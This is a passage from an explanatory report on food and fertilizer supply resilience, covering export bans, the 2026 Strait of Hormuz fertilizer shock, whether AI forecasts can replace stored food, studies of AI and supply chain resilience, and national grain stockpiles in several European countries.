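| Many countries, 2022 | About 17% of traded calories at the peak |
| India, white rice, 2023–24 | About a tenth of world rice trade |
| China, urea fertilizer, 2021–24 | About a tenth of world urea trade |

India withheld about a tenth of the rice trade, but only about 9% of the crop crosses a border, so this was less than 1% of the world's rice. If every country had shared that loss, with e at 0.2, the price would have risen by about 5%. But if only a fifth of the world's rice consumption is exposed to the world price, because other governments insulate their domestic prices, then t is 0.2 and a 1% loss raises the world price by 25%. The insulation that kept Asian shoppers calm therefore raised the price that West African importers paid after India's modest restriction.

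### The Strait of Hormuz and the price of fertilizer

The 2026 shock began when Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, after the United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February. The Gulf states export almost no grain but a lot of fertilizer. Arita, Wang and Glauber, in *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks*, calculate that the closure cut off about 21 million tonnes of yearly export capacity for urea, a nitrogen fertilizer, and about 4 million tonnes for diammonium phosphate. Urea prices roughly doubled through April, and diammonium phosphate prices rose by about 35%.

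Estimates of the Gulf's importance vary. Arita and colleagues estimate that about a third of seaborne fertilizer trade is at risk. The shipping association BIMCO, quoted in MarineLink's *Fertilizer Shipments Should Bounce Back with U.S.-Iran Deal* (2026), puts the Gulf's share of fertilizer shipments at only 16%, perhaps because it includes more products. The 21 million tonnes is a full year's capacity, but by mid-June the war had held up an estimated 3.9 million tonnes of urea, according to Food Security Portal's *Iran War*.

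Fertilizer makers had little spare capacity to replace even that. Existing plants typically run at 85–95% of capacity when prices are high, and a plant at 90% can raise its output by only a ninth. A new ammonia plant takes three to five years to build. Gulf producers slowed down because they had nowhere to store their urea, which heat and damp can spoil. A plant that has shut down needs five to eight weeks to restart.

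The damage also reached factories far from the Gulf. The region normally supplies 40–45% of the world's exported sulfur, which producers in Morocco and China need to make phosphate fertilizer. BIMCO found that world shipments of sulfur and phosphates had each fallen by almost 30% by June, compared with 12% for urea.

More than a month into the war, urea prices were up by about 40%, but wheat and maize prices had risen by only about 6% and soybean prices by less than 3%, and rice had become cheaper. Arita and Glauber attribute this mainly to the absence of the conditions behind earlier spikes, such as tight stocks, booming demand and bad harvests. In spring 2026 no major exporter banned grain sales or hinted that it might. Fertilizer shortages affect a harvest months later, and ample grain stocks allowed traders to wait and see how large the effect would be.

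Stable grain prices made the shock worse for farmers. In 2022 maize sold for about $255 a tonne and fertilizer for around $1,000, so a farmer had to sell about four tonnes of maize to buy a tonne of fertilizer. In spring 2026, with maize near $160 and diammonium phosphate near $725, it took four and a half tonnes. Large grain stocks protected food buyers but left farmers to absorb the cost, and some will use less fertilizer and harvest less.

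### Fertilizer that other countries kept back

Chinese urea was the obvious replacement for Gulf urea, but China has limited fertilizer exports since 2021 to keep prices low for its own farmers. Its urea exports fell from more than 5 million tonnes in 2021 to about 0.26 million in 2024. They recovered to 5.8 million in 2025, but by March 2026 Chinese exporters could sell little fertilizer abroad except ammonium sulfate and some specialty products.

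Russia, Egypt and Indonesia also limit fertilizer exports. Russia sets quotas twice a year. Egypt makes producers sell part of their output at home and diverts natural gas from them to power stations in summer. Indonesia licenses exports after domestic needs are met. Together with China, these countries accounted for 47% of nitrogen and phosphate exports from outside the Gulf in 2020–21.

Arita and colleagues used a fertilizer market model built at North Dakota State University to estimate how these governments could affect the price. The baseline assumes that the 2024 restrictions stay in place and that trade through the strait recovers to half its normal level by August 2026 and three-quarters by early 2027.

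| Policy | Change in urea exports | Effect on the urea price |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters go back to the pattern of 2019–21 | +6.1 million tonnes | Below its pre-war level by early 2027 |
| Small tightening | −1 million tonnes | $29 a tonne above the baseline |
| Severe tightening | −3.5 million tonnes | $134 a tonne above the baseline |
| New subsidies in South America and Southeast Asia | None assumed | Up to $55 a tonne above the baseline |

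The severe case would remove about 7% of the world's urea trade. Each extra million tonnes withheld raises the price more than the last, because buyers who can easily do without have already dropped out. The average increase per million tonnes is $38 in the severe case and $29 in the mild one. China was already exporting so little that it contributes none of the extra tightening, but almost all of the possible relief would come from China exporting more.

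Subsidies also insulate farmers from world prices. The Indian government fixes the retail price of urea and pays the rest of the cost, so t is close to zero for Indian farmers. When the world price doubles, they use about as much urea as before. Because India buys almost a fifth of the world's imported urea, farmers in Brazil, who pay the full price, then have to cut back more. Capping India's subsidy at its 2022–23 level lowered the world price by only 1–2% in the model, because even the capped subsidy shields farmers from most of the cost.

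### From April to December 2026

| Time | Strait of Hormuz | Fertilizer market |
|---|---|---|
| Late February to April | Closed | Urea price doubles |
| Late May and June | Interim deal; fertilizer shipments begin to recover | China lifts its urea ban; urea price eases |
| July | The deal collapses | Nitrogen prices high again |
| August and September | Still closed | Chinese urea reaches India; nitrogen prices fall back towards pre-war levels |
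| October and November | Still blockaded | Middle East fertilizer exports down 70% |

The effect of China's decision is easy to see in India, where the government buys urea in large tenders. In mid-August sellers offered India urea at 12% below the price it had paid in June, according to Business Standard's *India urea offers fall 12% as fertiliser supplies recover from war shock* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *China To Supply Bulk Of India's Fertilizer Tender In Major Sale* (2026) reported that China was set to supply most of the order. By 18 September nitrogen markets were returning to pre-war levels, according to Glauber and Arita's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (IFPRI, 2026).

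The strait stayed shut. MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) describes September talks about reopening it in stages, but the blockade was still in place in mid-November. *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (Rahman, 2026) gives an October figure much worse than the 50% recovery the model assumed by August. Nitrogen prices still fell sooner than in the model's baseline, partly because China relaxed its ban, which the baseline left in place. But if the model also makes prices fall too slowly after a shock, its $134 figure for a severe tightening may be too high.

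Lower prices can also mean that people have stopped buying. Jorge Moreira da Silva, who leads the UN task force on fertilizer shipments, said in November that farmers in Nepal could no longer afford fertilizer, and that 45 million people could face acute food insecurity if farmers kept missing planting seasons. In AFP's *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz* (2026), he says fertilizer prices have risen 30% since the blockades. That is hard to reconcile with nitrogen near its pre-war price unless other fertilizers have become much more expensive, as phosphate has. He asked the US and Iran to let through five fertilizer ships a day.

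Exporters have found ways to get oil around the blockade. *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* (Pan, 2026) reports that Gulf oil exports in November were still above 80% of their pre-war level, although several tankers had just struck mines. Some of the oil leaves through pipelines, which can't carry granular urea. *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) describes tankers that run through the strait at night with their tracking systems off and transfer their cargo in the Gulf of Oman.

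Restrictions on other fertilizers continued through the summer. In August, China was still restricting most of its fertilizer exports to keep domestic prices stable, according to the fertilizer research organization IFDC (2026). Russia raised its overall fertilizer quota to 20 million tonnes for June to November, but it has also restricted sulfur exports (Fertilizer Daily, 2026). Sulfur is already the scarcest ingredient in phosphate production, so Russia's restrictions made the shortage worse.

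The spare urea capacity that eased the crisis was in existing Chinese factories. Other countries could draw on it only once the Chinese government allowed exports, and no buyer could have counted on that in March.

### Planning on open trade

A program that chooses suppliers by cost buys everything from the cheapest exporter and doesn't account for the risk that an exporter will stop selling. Even if a miller overrides it and splits the order between two countries, the second supplier may offer less protection than it seems to, because countries tend to impose export bans at around the same time.

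If two exporting countries each have a 5% chance of banning exports in a given year and decide independently, the chance that both ban in the same year is 0.25%, or once in 400 years. If a ban by one makes a ban by the other 50% likely, the chance is 2.5%, or once in 40 years. A risk model that treated the two decisions as independent would therefore underestimate the chance of a joint ban by a factor of ten. There have been only four big waves of food export restrictions since 2007, so no company has enough data to measure the link well.

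The second supplier also sells at the world price, so in the drought example, a miller who buys from an exporter that stayed open still pays $240 for wheat that would have cost $220 under open trade. Only flour and grain already inside the country are safe from a foreign ban.

AI didn't create this problem, and a buyer with a spreadsheet makes the same assumption. The problem matters more as companies hold less stock and depend more on the next delivery. An optimizing system can learn from bank holidays and late lorries to hold a little more flour, but an export ban depends on what a few ministers think voters will accept, and they often give no warning. Arita and colleagues describe fertilizer export decisions as often opaque and made with little or no notice.

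### Whether forecasts could prevent bans

No published study appears to have tested whether AI forecasts make export bans more or less likely, so the arguments on both sides rest on reasoning and a few past cases.

Early warning might prevent some bans. In April 2022 the Indian government was still promoting wheat exports, but it banned them a few weeks later, when it became clear how badly heat had damaged the crop. With a more accurate forecast in March, officials could have limited exports gradually or bought more grain for the public reserve, and foreign buyers could have found other suppliers before the ban. The G20 created its Agricultural Market Information System partly because governments with poor information had panicked in earlier crises.

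But a forecast that warns a minister of a bad harvest also gives her a reason to ban exports before neighbouring countries do. A ban helps a country most if imposed while there is still grain to keep at home, so an extra month's notice could simply bring the ban forward by a month. If several ministries rely on the same satellite forecast, they may all decide to ban exports in the same week. In the typhoon simulation, the LLM agents for all four firms similarly stocked up in response to one warning.

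Suppose better forecasts help farmers and traders reduce a 2% shortfall to 1.8%. With t at 0.5, the formula gives a world price rise of 18% instead of 20%. But if the same forecasts lead a few more governments to insulate, and t falls to 0.45, the price rises by 20% again. A 10% cut in t exactly cancels a 10% cut in the shortfall, whatever the other numbers are.

Companies might gain more by forecasting the bans, because some governments follow a fairly clear pattern. Since 2021, China has tightened or loosened its fertilizer export controls largely according to domestic prices, so an importer could watch those prices and order early when they rise. But if many importers did this with similar software, they would all order at once, push up Chinese prices and make a ban more likely.

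## Whether forecasts and faster rerouting can replace stock

An importer who sees an export ban coming can order early, but only if somebody still has grain to sell. The best reply to the claim that AI makes food supplies fragile depends on the same condition. The reply is that a buyer who learns of a disruption early enough can order elsewhere before it begins, so a good warning replaces stored food and costs less.

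### Ten days' warning of a port closure

Suppose a miller uses 100 tonnes of imported wheat a day and keeps five days' supply, the most that British millers reported in 2020. The port that handles this wheat closes for 20 days. The miller can order through a second port, but that wheat takes eight days to arrive. For this miller,

days without wheat = delivery time − days of stock − days of warning,

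or zero if the result is negative. With no warning, the mill stops for three days and misses 300 tonnes. With ten days' warning, the new wheat can arrive before the first port closes. Three more days of stock would also have kept the mill running, but the miller would have had to pay for that stock all year.

Now suppose ten such millers use the first port and all get the same warning. Together they need 1,000 tonnes a day, but the second port can handle only 300 tonnes a day beyond its normal traffic.

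| | Wheat missing, one miller reroutes | Wheat missing, all ten reroute |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 300 of 2,000 tonnes (15%) | 11,400 of 20,000 tonnes (57%) |
| Ten days' warning | None | 8,400 tonnes (42%) |
| No warning, three more days of stock each | None | 8,400 tonnes (42%) |

The warning lets the second port work at full capacity for 22 days instead of 12, which brings in 3,000 more tonnes. For a group of buyers, a warning adds supply equal to the number of days' notice times the spare capacity per day. If the second port had no spare capacity, the warning would not help the ten millers as a group, although whoever ordered first would still gain at the others' expense.

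A longer warning helps more. With 30 days' notice, the ten millers would miss only 2,400 tonnes. But 6,600 tonnes would arrive before the closure, more than the 5,000 they normally keep, so they would need empty silos and the money to fill them. In this case, the warning would let the millers hold extra stock for three weeks instead of all year, which is much cheaper, but it would not replace the stock.

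Real warnings are also uncertain and, as in the typhoon simulation, a false alarm leaves buyers with goods they didn't need.

Some disruptions start where buyers can't see them. A baker can read about a port strike but may not know that the mill depends on a single quarry for its calcium carbonate. *Detecting Early Warning Signals by Tracing Supply Chain Disruptions* (2026) proposes that companies share a small amount of information through software agents, which trace a disruption along the chain while each company keeps control of its own records. The researchers expect some companies to prefer a small-scale version of the system to save on setup and maintenance, which may weaken the warnings.

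### Monsoon forecasts for farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent weekly monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Farmers who sow after the first showers can lose the crop if a dry spell follows, so they need to know when continuous rain will begin in their own area. Most public forecasts cover only the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at India's southern tip, and that date does little to predict when it will reach other regions.

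*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) compared six AI weather models on this task, and the ministry's programme used two of them. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* how they combined those two models with a statistical model of what farmers already know.

Forecasters often test a new forecast of when the rains will begin against the historical average date. When the rains are late, that average still implies by late June that they have probably begun. For one region where the rains had not started by 26 June, the historical dates gave a 9% chance that they would begin in the following week. The researchers' model, which took the delay into account, gave 42%.

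Against this tougher standard, the AI models alone didn't reliably beat the farmers' own expectations at longer lead times, but the combined forecast did. One week ahead, its error score was about 15% better than that of the model of farmers' expectations. The advantage shrank with time but lasted up to four weeks, or three in a test on older weather records. In 2025 the monsoon paused unusually on its way north, and the combined forecast predicted the dry period.

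A grain buyer should judge warnings in the same way. If traders already know about a drought, even an accurate AI forecast of it gives them nothing new to act on.

According to Aitken and colleagues, randomized experiments have found that farmers change their planting and spending when they receive weather forecasts. They argue that these decisions are a better test of a forecast than one season's yields or profits. For example, a farmer warned of a possible dry spell may buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a normal year. If the rains arrive on time, the farmer harvests less than a neighbour who ignored the forecast, but was still right to take the precaution. In this case, a better forecast makes the farm less efficient and more resilient.

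This test shows whether forecasts are useful to farmers who understand them, but not how much more food those farmers produce as a result. Nobody can therefore calculate how much less grain a government needs to store because of the Indian programme.

The programme may be less likely to cause a rush like the one the ten millers caused. It gave farmers probabilities rather than telling them when to sow, because a 30% chance of a false start may be too risky for a family that lives off its crop but acceptable to one with a salary. Farmers who receive the same forecast can therefore make different choices.

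### Famine warnings

Relief agencies get much longer notice than farmers. FEWS NET, the famine early-warning network that the United States has funded for 40 years, publishes outlooks up to eight months ahead. A newer machine-learning model from IFPRI and UNICEF covers 29 countries and uses more than 100 indicators to forecast up to 12 months ahead, according to HLPE-FSN. Another model uses 11.2 million news articles to improve district-level predictions in 21 countries.

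These models work well for droughts, because satellites can measure rainfall, soil moisture and plant growth. They are much weaker on war, the main cause of acute hunger in at least 20 of the 59 countries that the Global Report on Food Crises tracks. A European Commission review found that only four of the forecasting studies it examined used conflict data. One model for the Horn of Africa completely missed the famine that followed the outbreak of war in Tigray, Ethiopia, in November 2020. Conflict data had shown signs of trouble three months before the official hunger classifications did, so using it better might have given some warning.

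*AI and Global Food Security*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes several tools that governments and agencies have begun to use. The World Food Programme has tested a model in four countries that predicts what people will be eating over the next 60 days. Kenya's drought agency worked with the University of California, Berkeley, to add forecasts of acute malnutrition to its warning system. CSIS gives no figure for how much sooner aid arrived because of any of these tools.

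The researchers doubt that better forecasts would be enough. Politics, limited resources and obstacles to delivery can stop decision-makers from sending help even when the data are perfect. Eight months is plenty of time to ship grain from anywhere in the world, but someone must own the grain, pay to ship it and get it past the fighting. The warning systems also depend on funding. The American government severely disrupted one of them, FEWS NET, when it dismantled its aid agency, USAID, in early 2025.

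### Chinese companies that use more AI

If information can replace stock, companies that use more AI should cope better with shocks. Several studies of Chinese listed companies report that they do, but most of the measures these studies use have little to do with whether customers got their goods.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Agricultural Supply Chain Resilience* (Zou, Shi and Yang, 2026) is the study closest to food. It uses 9,988 yearly records from Chinese farming, food-processing and food-trading companies between 2010 and 2024, and measures AI use by the share of a company's assets invested in AI. Companies that invested a larger share scored better on both measures of resilience (resistance and recovery).

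Resistance is the money customers owe the company, divided by its revenue. The reasoning is that a supplier waiting for many late payments is short of cash and likely to have disputes with its customers. The ratio may be a fair measure of financial strain at a slaughterhouse. But supermarket customers pay at the till, so a supermarket would score well even with empty shelves.

Zou and colleagues measure recovery by how closely production follows demand. They use a company's selling expenses to represent demand and add the change in its stock to get production, so the difference between the two is just the change in stock. Suppose a miller has selling expenses of 10 million yuan and uses up 2 million yuan of stored flour during a shortage. Their measure would put production at 8 million against demand of 10 million and count the gap as weak recovery, even though the miller used the reserve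 as intended.

Zou and colleagues also found that companies that invested more in AI depended less on their five largest suppliers and customers, and they identify this diversification as one of the main ways AI improved resilience. This is evidence against the worry that AI tools lead buyers to send every order to the cheapest mill. However, a study of listed Chinese drone makers, *人工智能技术对无人机企业供应链韧性的影响* (2025), found that AI improved resilience partly by making supply chains more concentrated. The two studies link resilience to opposite changes in concentration, and AI's effect on the number of suppliers may differ between industries.

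Two other studies measure AI use by counting AI-related words in annual reports. A company can write about AI without using it, so the count partly reflects what managers want investors to hear. *Research on the Impact of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence on Supply Chain Resilience* (2025) covers 2012 to 2023 and scores resilience with an index of eleven items. These include total assets, the shares of staff with degrees and in technical jobs, and administrative costs relative to revenue, which are used as a measure of spare resources. A large technology company with high administrative costs therefore scores well before any shock happens. It is also the kind of company that writes about AI.

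The estimated effect is small. Going from no mentions of AI to about 125, close to the highest count in the sample, raises the index by about a quarter of a standard deviation (the typical gap between a company and the average).

The same study used the number of days a company holds its stock as an alternative measure of resilience, with fewer days counted as better. It estimated that a company that mentions AI 30 times in its report holds about five and a half fewer days of stock than a similar company that mentions it 10 times. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Supply Chain Resilience?* (2025), which covers 2009 to 2022, also found that stock moved faster at companies that wrote more about AI, and presents this as one way AI improves resilience.

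These results support the first part of the fragility claim, that AI reduces slack. They match the trials at Alibaba and JD.com, where AI also cut stock. But a study that counts low stock as a sign of resilience cannot show whether low stock makes a company fragile.

### Reverse causation and survey answers

The studies also can't easily show whether AI made companies resilient or whether companies that were already resilient were more likely to buy it. A food processor whose customers pay on time has cash to spend on software, and one that has just lost its main supplier may cancel its AI project. Zou and colleagues compare each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as a good location, but not the effect of a good year that brings both prompt payments and an AI budget.

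*Research on the Impact of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence on Supply Chain Resilience* is weaker on this point because it mainly compares different companies in the same industry. The paper tried to rule out reverse causation by using AI mentions from an earlier year, and the estimated effect fell by about a third and was only marginally significant. Even that test can't rule out reverse causation, because a company that was strong last year is usually strong this year too.

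*How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Supply Chain Resilience?* reports that companies inside the 11 AI pilot zones the Chinese government has approved since May 2019 became more resilient than similar companies elsewhere. This is the best of the tests, since companies did not choose to be in a zone because of their own supply chains. But the government probably chose places with strong technology industries that were already pulling ahead. The paper also uses the number of industrial robots in each province to predict AI use. That method works only if robots affect resilience solely through AI, but a robot without AI can also keep a factory running when workers are ill.

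Surveys avoid the odd accounting measures by asking managers directly, but they depend on the managers' own ratings. *Artificial Intelligence Usage and Supply Chain Resilience* (2025) surveyed 231 managers at Chinese manufacturers, who rated their company's use of AI, its efficiency and its ability to recover from disruptions on seven-point scales. Each standard deviation increase in rated AI use was associated with a modest 0.23 standard deviation increase in rated resilience. Companies rated as more efficient were also rated as more resilient, the opposite of a trade-off.

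But one person gave all the ratings for each company, and a manager who is proud of the company is likely to rate everything highly. The researchers checked for this by testing whether a single factor explained most of the variation in the answers. It explained 30%, which they considered low enough, but this test can easily miss a general tendency to give high ratings. They also surveyed only companies that had already invested in AI, so the results don't show how a company without it would have done.

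The benefits may also depend on how good a company's data is. In the survey, AI was associated with greater resilience at companies with stronger digital systems. *人工智能技术对产业链供应链韧性的影响* (2026), a study of all Chinese listed companies from 2009 to 2022, found that AI at first reduced resilience and improved it only as companies got better at collecting and processing data.

A more convincing study would measure how much AI each company used before a particular shock, such as the lockdowns of early 2020, and compare the share of customers' orders each delivered during it. It would also have to record how much stock each company held at the start, to separate the effect of better information from the effect of larger stocks.

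### Which shocks a warning can cover

Information can replace stock if it arrives before the disruption and another supplier has food to sell and can deliver it. The table shows whether several kinds of shock meet these conditions.

| Shock | Likely warning | Other supplies | What information can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at one mill | None | Other mills with spare hours | Find a new mill quickly, while stock covers the wait |
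| Late monsoon in one region | Up to about four weeks | Farmers can sow later or change crops | Prevent some of the loss |
| Drought in one exporting country | Weeks to months | Other exporters and stored grain | Do most of the work, if trade stays open |
| War that closes a shipping route | Little or none | Only factories and ports with spare capacity | Show who will run short and share out what is left |
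| Export bans in several countries at once | Days at most | Grain already inside the country | Very little |

A worldwide harvest failure is harder to classify because forecasters can see it coming but buyers have nowhere else to go. Suppose the harvest is 2% short, there is no spare grain in store, and a 10% price rise cuts use by 1%. If traders learn of the shortfall halfway through the year, people must use 4% less for the remaining six months, and the price rises 40%. Had traders known from the start, people would have used 2% less all year and the price would have risen 20%.

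The early forecast halves the price peak, which matters a great deal to poor families, but the world still has 2% less grain. The forecast works only if traders, like those in Gouel's soybean model, store some of the grain that people would have eaten in the first six months. In a global shortage, a forecast is useful because it tells people when to build up stock.

A company that relies on warnings can also become less prepared for shocks that come without one. Suppose that nine out of ten port closures come with ten days' notice. The miller, who used to lose three days at every closure, now loses them only when there is no warning, or 0.3 days per closure on average. If he then trusts the warnings enough to cut his stock from five days to two, the average rises to 0.6 days, still far below the original three. But an unpredicted closure now stops his mill for six days instead of three, and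 longer still if other millers have also cut their stocks and all turn to the second port at once.

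## Why companies hold less reserve than a society may want

A miller who trusts early warnings and cuts his stock from five days to two saves money every day. When a port closes without notice, he bears only part of the loss, and the rest falls on the bakers who run out of flour and the families who run out of bread. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. As a result, a level of stock that is right for a company can be too low for everyone else.

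### One sack of flour

Suppose a grocer could keep one extra sack of flour all year. Storing it costs 40p, and there is a 5% chance each year that a shortage will let the grocer sell it for a margin of £2. The expected gain is 0.05 × £2, or 10p, so the grocer doesn't keep the sack. But if a customer who goes without flour loses £15 through more expensive meals, wasted journeys or hunger, the expected benefit to the public is 0.05 × £15, or 75p. That is more than the 40p storage cost, so somebody should keep the sack.

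The £15 is the uncertain number. Keeping the sack is worthwhile if it prevents a loss of more than 40p ÷ 0.05, or £8. Suppose the sack costs the grocer £8 and normally sells for £10. If the elasticity of demand is −0.1, as in the earlier grain examples, an 8% shortage would raise the price to about £23, so the last sack would be worth £15 more to its buyer than it cost the grocer. In a shortage of less than about 5%, that difference would be under £8, and the grocer's decision would also suit the public. These prices understate the loss to people who can't afford to bid.

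Better optimization doesn't close the gap. A system set to maximize the grocer's profit will also leave out the sack. A more accurate estimate of the risk rarely changes that decision, because at any yearly chance of a shortage between 2.7% and 20%, the public would want the sack and the grocer would not. Accuracy can even widen the gap, since a manager who remembers the last shortage may put the chance at 25% and keep the sack, while software that correctly puts it at 5% will remove it. AI could also make storage cheaper, but at a 5% chance the cost would have to fall by three-quarters, to 10p, before the grocer kept the sack.

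A high enough price in a shortage would also persuade the grocer to hold a reserve. At £16 a sack the margin would be £8, and the expected gain would cover the storage. Grain traders hold stock for this reason, and the storage model assumes that prices can rise in a shortage. Shopkeepers can rarely raise prices that much, because customers resent it and the law may forbid it. California capped rises in egg prices at 10% in the spring of 2020, according to UW–Madison AAE. Under the same cap, the sack would sell for £11 and the expected gain would be only 15p.

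Companies can also hold too much reserve. Suppose the grocer often sells out of flour on Saturdays while the shop next door still has some. A customer who walks there loses perhaps 50p in inconvenience, but the grocer loses the whole £2 margin to a rival.

| Shortage | Chance per year | Grocer's expected gain | Public's expected gain | Outcome if storage costs 40p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the region | 5% | 10p | 75p | Grocer holds too little |
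| In one shop, with flour next door | 30% | 60p | 15p | Grocer holds too much |
| Across the region, but very rare | 1% | 2p | 15p | Grocer is right to hold none |

### How one company's reserve protects others

Alternative suppliers are also a reserve, and their benefits spread further than those of stored flour. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) models companies that each need several made-to-order inputs and can have more than one supplier for each. Any supply relationship may fail because of a strike, a fire or a late shipment, and a company can spend money to make failure less likely. It can produce only if at least one supplier of every input delivers, and those suppliers depend on their own suppliers in the same way.

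Suppose every company needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers of each. Let x be the chance that a relationship works and r the share of companies able to produce. A given supplier then delivers with probability x × r, and in a very long chain

r = [1 − (1 − x × r)²]².

| Chance that each relationship works | Companies able to produce if each needs one input | Companies able to produce if each needs two inputs |
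|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 97% |
| 85% | 97% | 86% |
| 84.4% | 97% | 81% |
| 84% | 96% | 0% |

With two inputs, production collapses when reliability falls just below 84.4%. Each company that stops producing forces some of its customers to stop too, and below that point the failures keep spreading. Elliott and colleagues call this point a precipice. They proved that a planner seeking the greatest public benefit would never leave a network there, but that companies choosing for themselves end up there over a range of profits and costs. A company gains less from its own backups when other companies are more reliable, so companies stop spending on backups too soon.

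Ordinary disruptions, such as separate strikes and fires, hardly change the total output of a network at the precipice because their effects average out. But a small setback that weakens every relationship at once, such as tighter credit, can make the network collapse. Companies need several quarters to build new relationships, so they can't repair the damage quickly.

Elliott and colleagues identify two reasons why companies spend too little on reliability. When a company stays open, its customers keep part of the benefit, and so do the companies that buy from it directly or indirectly. A company can also take business from rivals that have shut down, which encourages it to spend too much, but at the precipice this effect is weaker than the other two. A subsidy for backups raises output somewhat, but over a range of subsidies the network stays at the precipice.

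The collapse is sudden only in very long chains. In a five-stage chain, a fall in x from 85% to 84% lowers the share of companies able to produce from 90% to 87%. Bread production has about five stages, and a baker can buy ordinary flour from any mill. The model fits specialized packaging or machine parts better than it fits wheat.

Suppliers can have reason to limit spare capacity even without rare shocks. *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?* (Capponi, Du and Stiglitz, 2024) models suppliers who must choose their capacity before they know demand. Suppose a mill can pack 100 pallets of small flour bags during a rush and earn £30 on each, or £3,000. With another packing line it could sell 150, but the extra flour would lower the price and cut the profit to £18 a pallet, or £2,700. The mill would earn less with the line even if the machine were free, while its customers would get 50%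 more flour at a lower price.

Capponi and colleagues suggest subsidies for capacity, more competition, and more orders placed in advance, so that suppliers can count on recovering the cost of a new line. They don't recommend capacity for every contingency, which would cost more than it is worth. Retailers, however, have reasons to avoid committing to orders in advance. Paulus, Obersteiner and Ranger (2025) note in *Getting into the doughnut* that a retailer can protect itself with short, flexible contracts that let it switch suppliers easily, which moves the risk to the producers. Software that looks for the best offer every week would make such contracts more attractive.

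The level of competition also matters. Jeff Hadachek estimates that processors in most American food markets have 15–25% of the market power a monopoly would have, according to UW–Madison AAE. In 2021 the US Department of Agriculture offered $500 million to help new meat and poultry companies start up. In his model, such support helps mainly where processors have a lot of market power.

Some economists reach the opposite conclusion about reserves. In *Supply Chain Resilience*, Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023) modelled companies that sell competing brands and can buy from a supplier at home, a supplier abroad, or both. Under one standard model of demand, the benefit that companies fail to capture exactly offsets the business they take from rivals, so a government has no reason to encourage second suppliers except to make up for prices that are too high. If shoppers become more sensitive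 to price as prices rise, as they do for many consumer goods, companies may buy too much protection, and the best policy can be to tax second suppliers.

This result applies to brands of pasta, where a shopper who can't find one buys another. It doesn't apply to flour as a whole, because shoppers can't switch brands when every brand has run out. Calvó López and Golub argue in *Strategies to secure America's supply chains* that whole economies can find more substitutes than single companies can, which would make the public's loss smaller than the number of missing deliveries suggests.

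Companies do have an incentive to prepare. Grossman and colleagues quote an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that disruptions cost a company 42% of one year's pre-tax earnings over a decade. A company would therefore pay up to about 4% of its yearly earnings to avoid them all. Nobody in this literature has measured what food disruptions cost the public, so the models give reasons to expect a gap but not its size.

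### Stocks that companies must hold

A government can close the gap by requiring companies to hold more. Switzerland has done this since the Cold War. The Federal Office for National Economic Supply (FONES) decides which goods to store and bases most quantities on average demand over the past three years. Anyone who imports more than a set minimum of these goods has to sign a storage contract. According to FONES's *Strategic stockpiling*, each contract fixes the quantity, quality and place of storage, but the company owns the goods and sells them through its normal channels as it replaces them. This rotation keeps the stock fresh, whatever software the company uses to order its other goods.

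The government guarantees the bank loans that pay for the goods and allows extra tax write-offs. The industry runs a fund that charges a levy on imports, pays for storage and covers losses if prices fall. Consumers presumably pay the levy in the price of their food. Swissinfo puts the cost at 7 francs per resident a year.

At the end of 2025, companies held 160,000 tonnes of bread wheat, 15% more than the four months' supply the government required, according to BWL's *Berichterstattung über die Aufsichtstätigkeit und die Garantiefonds der Pflichtlagerorganisationen* (2026). Cooking oils were 6% short of their target and coffee 8% short, because companies were still building up those stocks. Inspectors made more than 800 checks on all kinds of compulsory stock that year and found 19 violations.

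Food and feed stocks totalled about 690,000 tonnes in 2025 and cost 61.4 million francs, or roughly 90 francs a tonne. With a 5% chance each year that the country will need the stock, it is worth holding if a missing kilogram would cost the public more than 1.80 francs. With a 1% chance, the threshold is 9 francs. The government's choice of four months implies a judgement about this risk but isn't based on a record of past shortages.

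Swiss farmers drew on fodder reserves in 2026 after drought reduced local fodder and low water on the Rhine and Danube delayed imports of soya meal. World supplies were sufficient, but lorries and trains were already full of other goods. From 1 September the government let companies release up to 20% of their protein feed reserves, about 16,000 tonnes, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss farmers draw on fodder reserves*. A better forecast could not have replaced this stock once spare transport had run out. Officials approved a similar release in 2018, but the rivers recovered and nobody needed it.

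Finland also requires some companies to hold stocks, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Methods and tools*. The state owns the grain reserve, although companies rotate the grain through their normal business. The reserve covers nine months of normal consumption, according to the agency's *Finland has no shortage of fuels or grain* (2026). A fee, paid mainly on electricity, will raise about €66 million in 2026 and about €92 million in 2027 for all the country's emergency supplies.

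Nine months of grain don't guarantee bread in the shops, because somebody also has to mill the grain, bake the bread and deliver it. The same assessment lists grocery shops' reliability during disruptions, back-up water systems and fertilizer supply among the things Finland still has to improve.

### Reserves rebuilt since 2022

Norway gave up its grain stocks in 2005. It began stockpiling again on the recommendation of a commission that the government set up after Russia invaded Ukraine. The state owns the grain and pays private companies to store it. It contracted for 30,000 tonnes across 2024 and 2025 and aims to have 82,500 tonnes by the end of the decade, according to World Grain's *Norway signs emergency grain stockpile deal*. One contract, with the food company Lantmännen, runs for 25 years, which makes it harder for a later government to cancel the reserve after years without a crisis.

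Sweden wound down its Cold War reserves by 2001 and set aside 575 million kronor (€53.7 million) to start new ones in 2026, beginning in the four northernmost counties. *Mat i hela landet oavsett vad som händer*, a report by the Swedish Board of Agriculture, cites the region's short growing seasons, few farmers and dependence on lorries and trains from the south. The state buys the grain and companies rotate it, but the full amount must always be at the agreed place, and only the government can release it, according to slides from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences (SLU, 2026). The north has so few grain companies that the state may have to rotate some of the stock itself.

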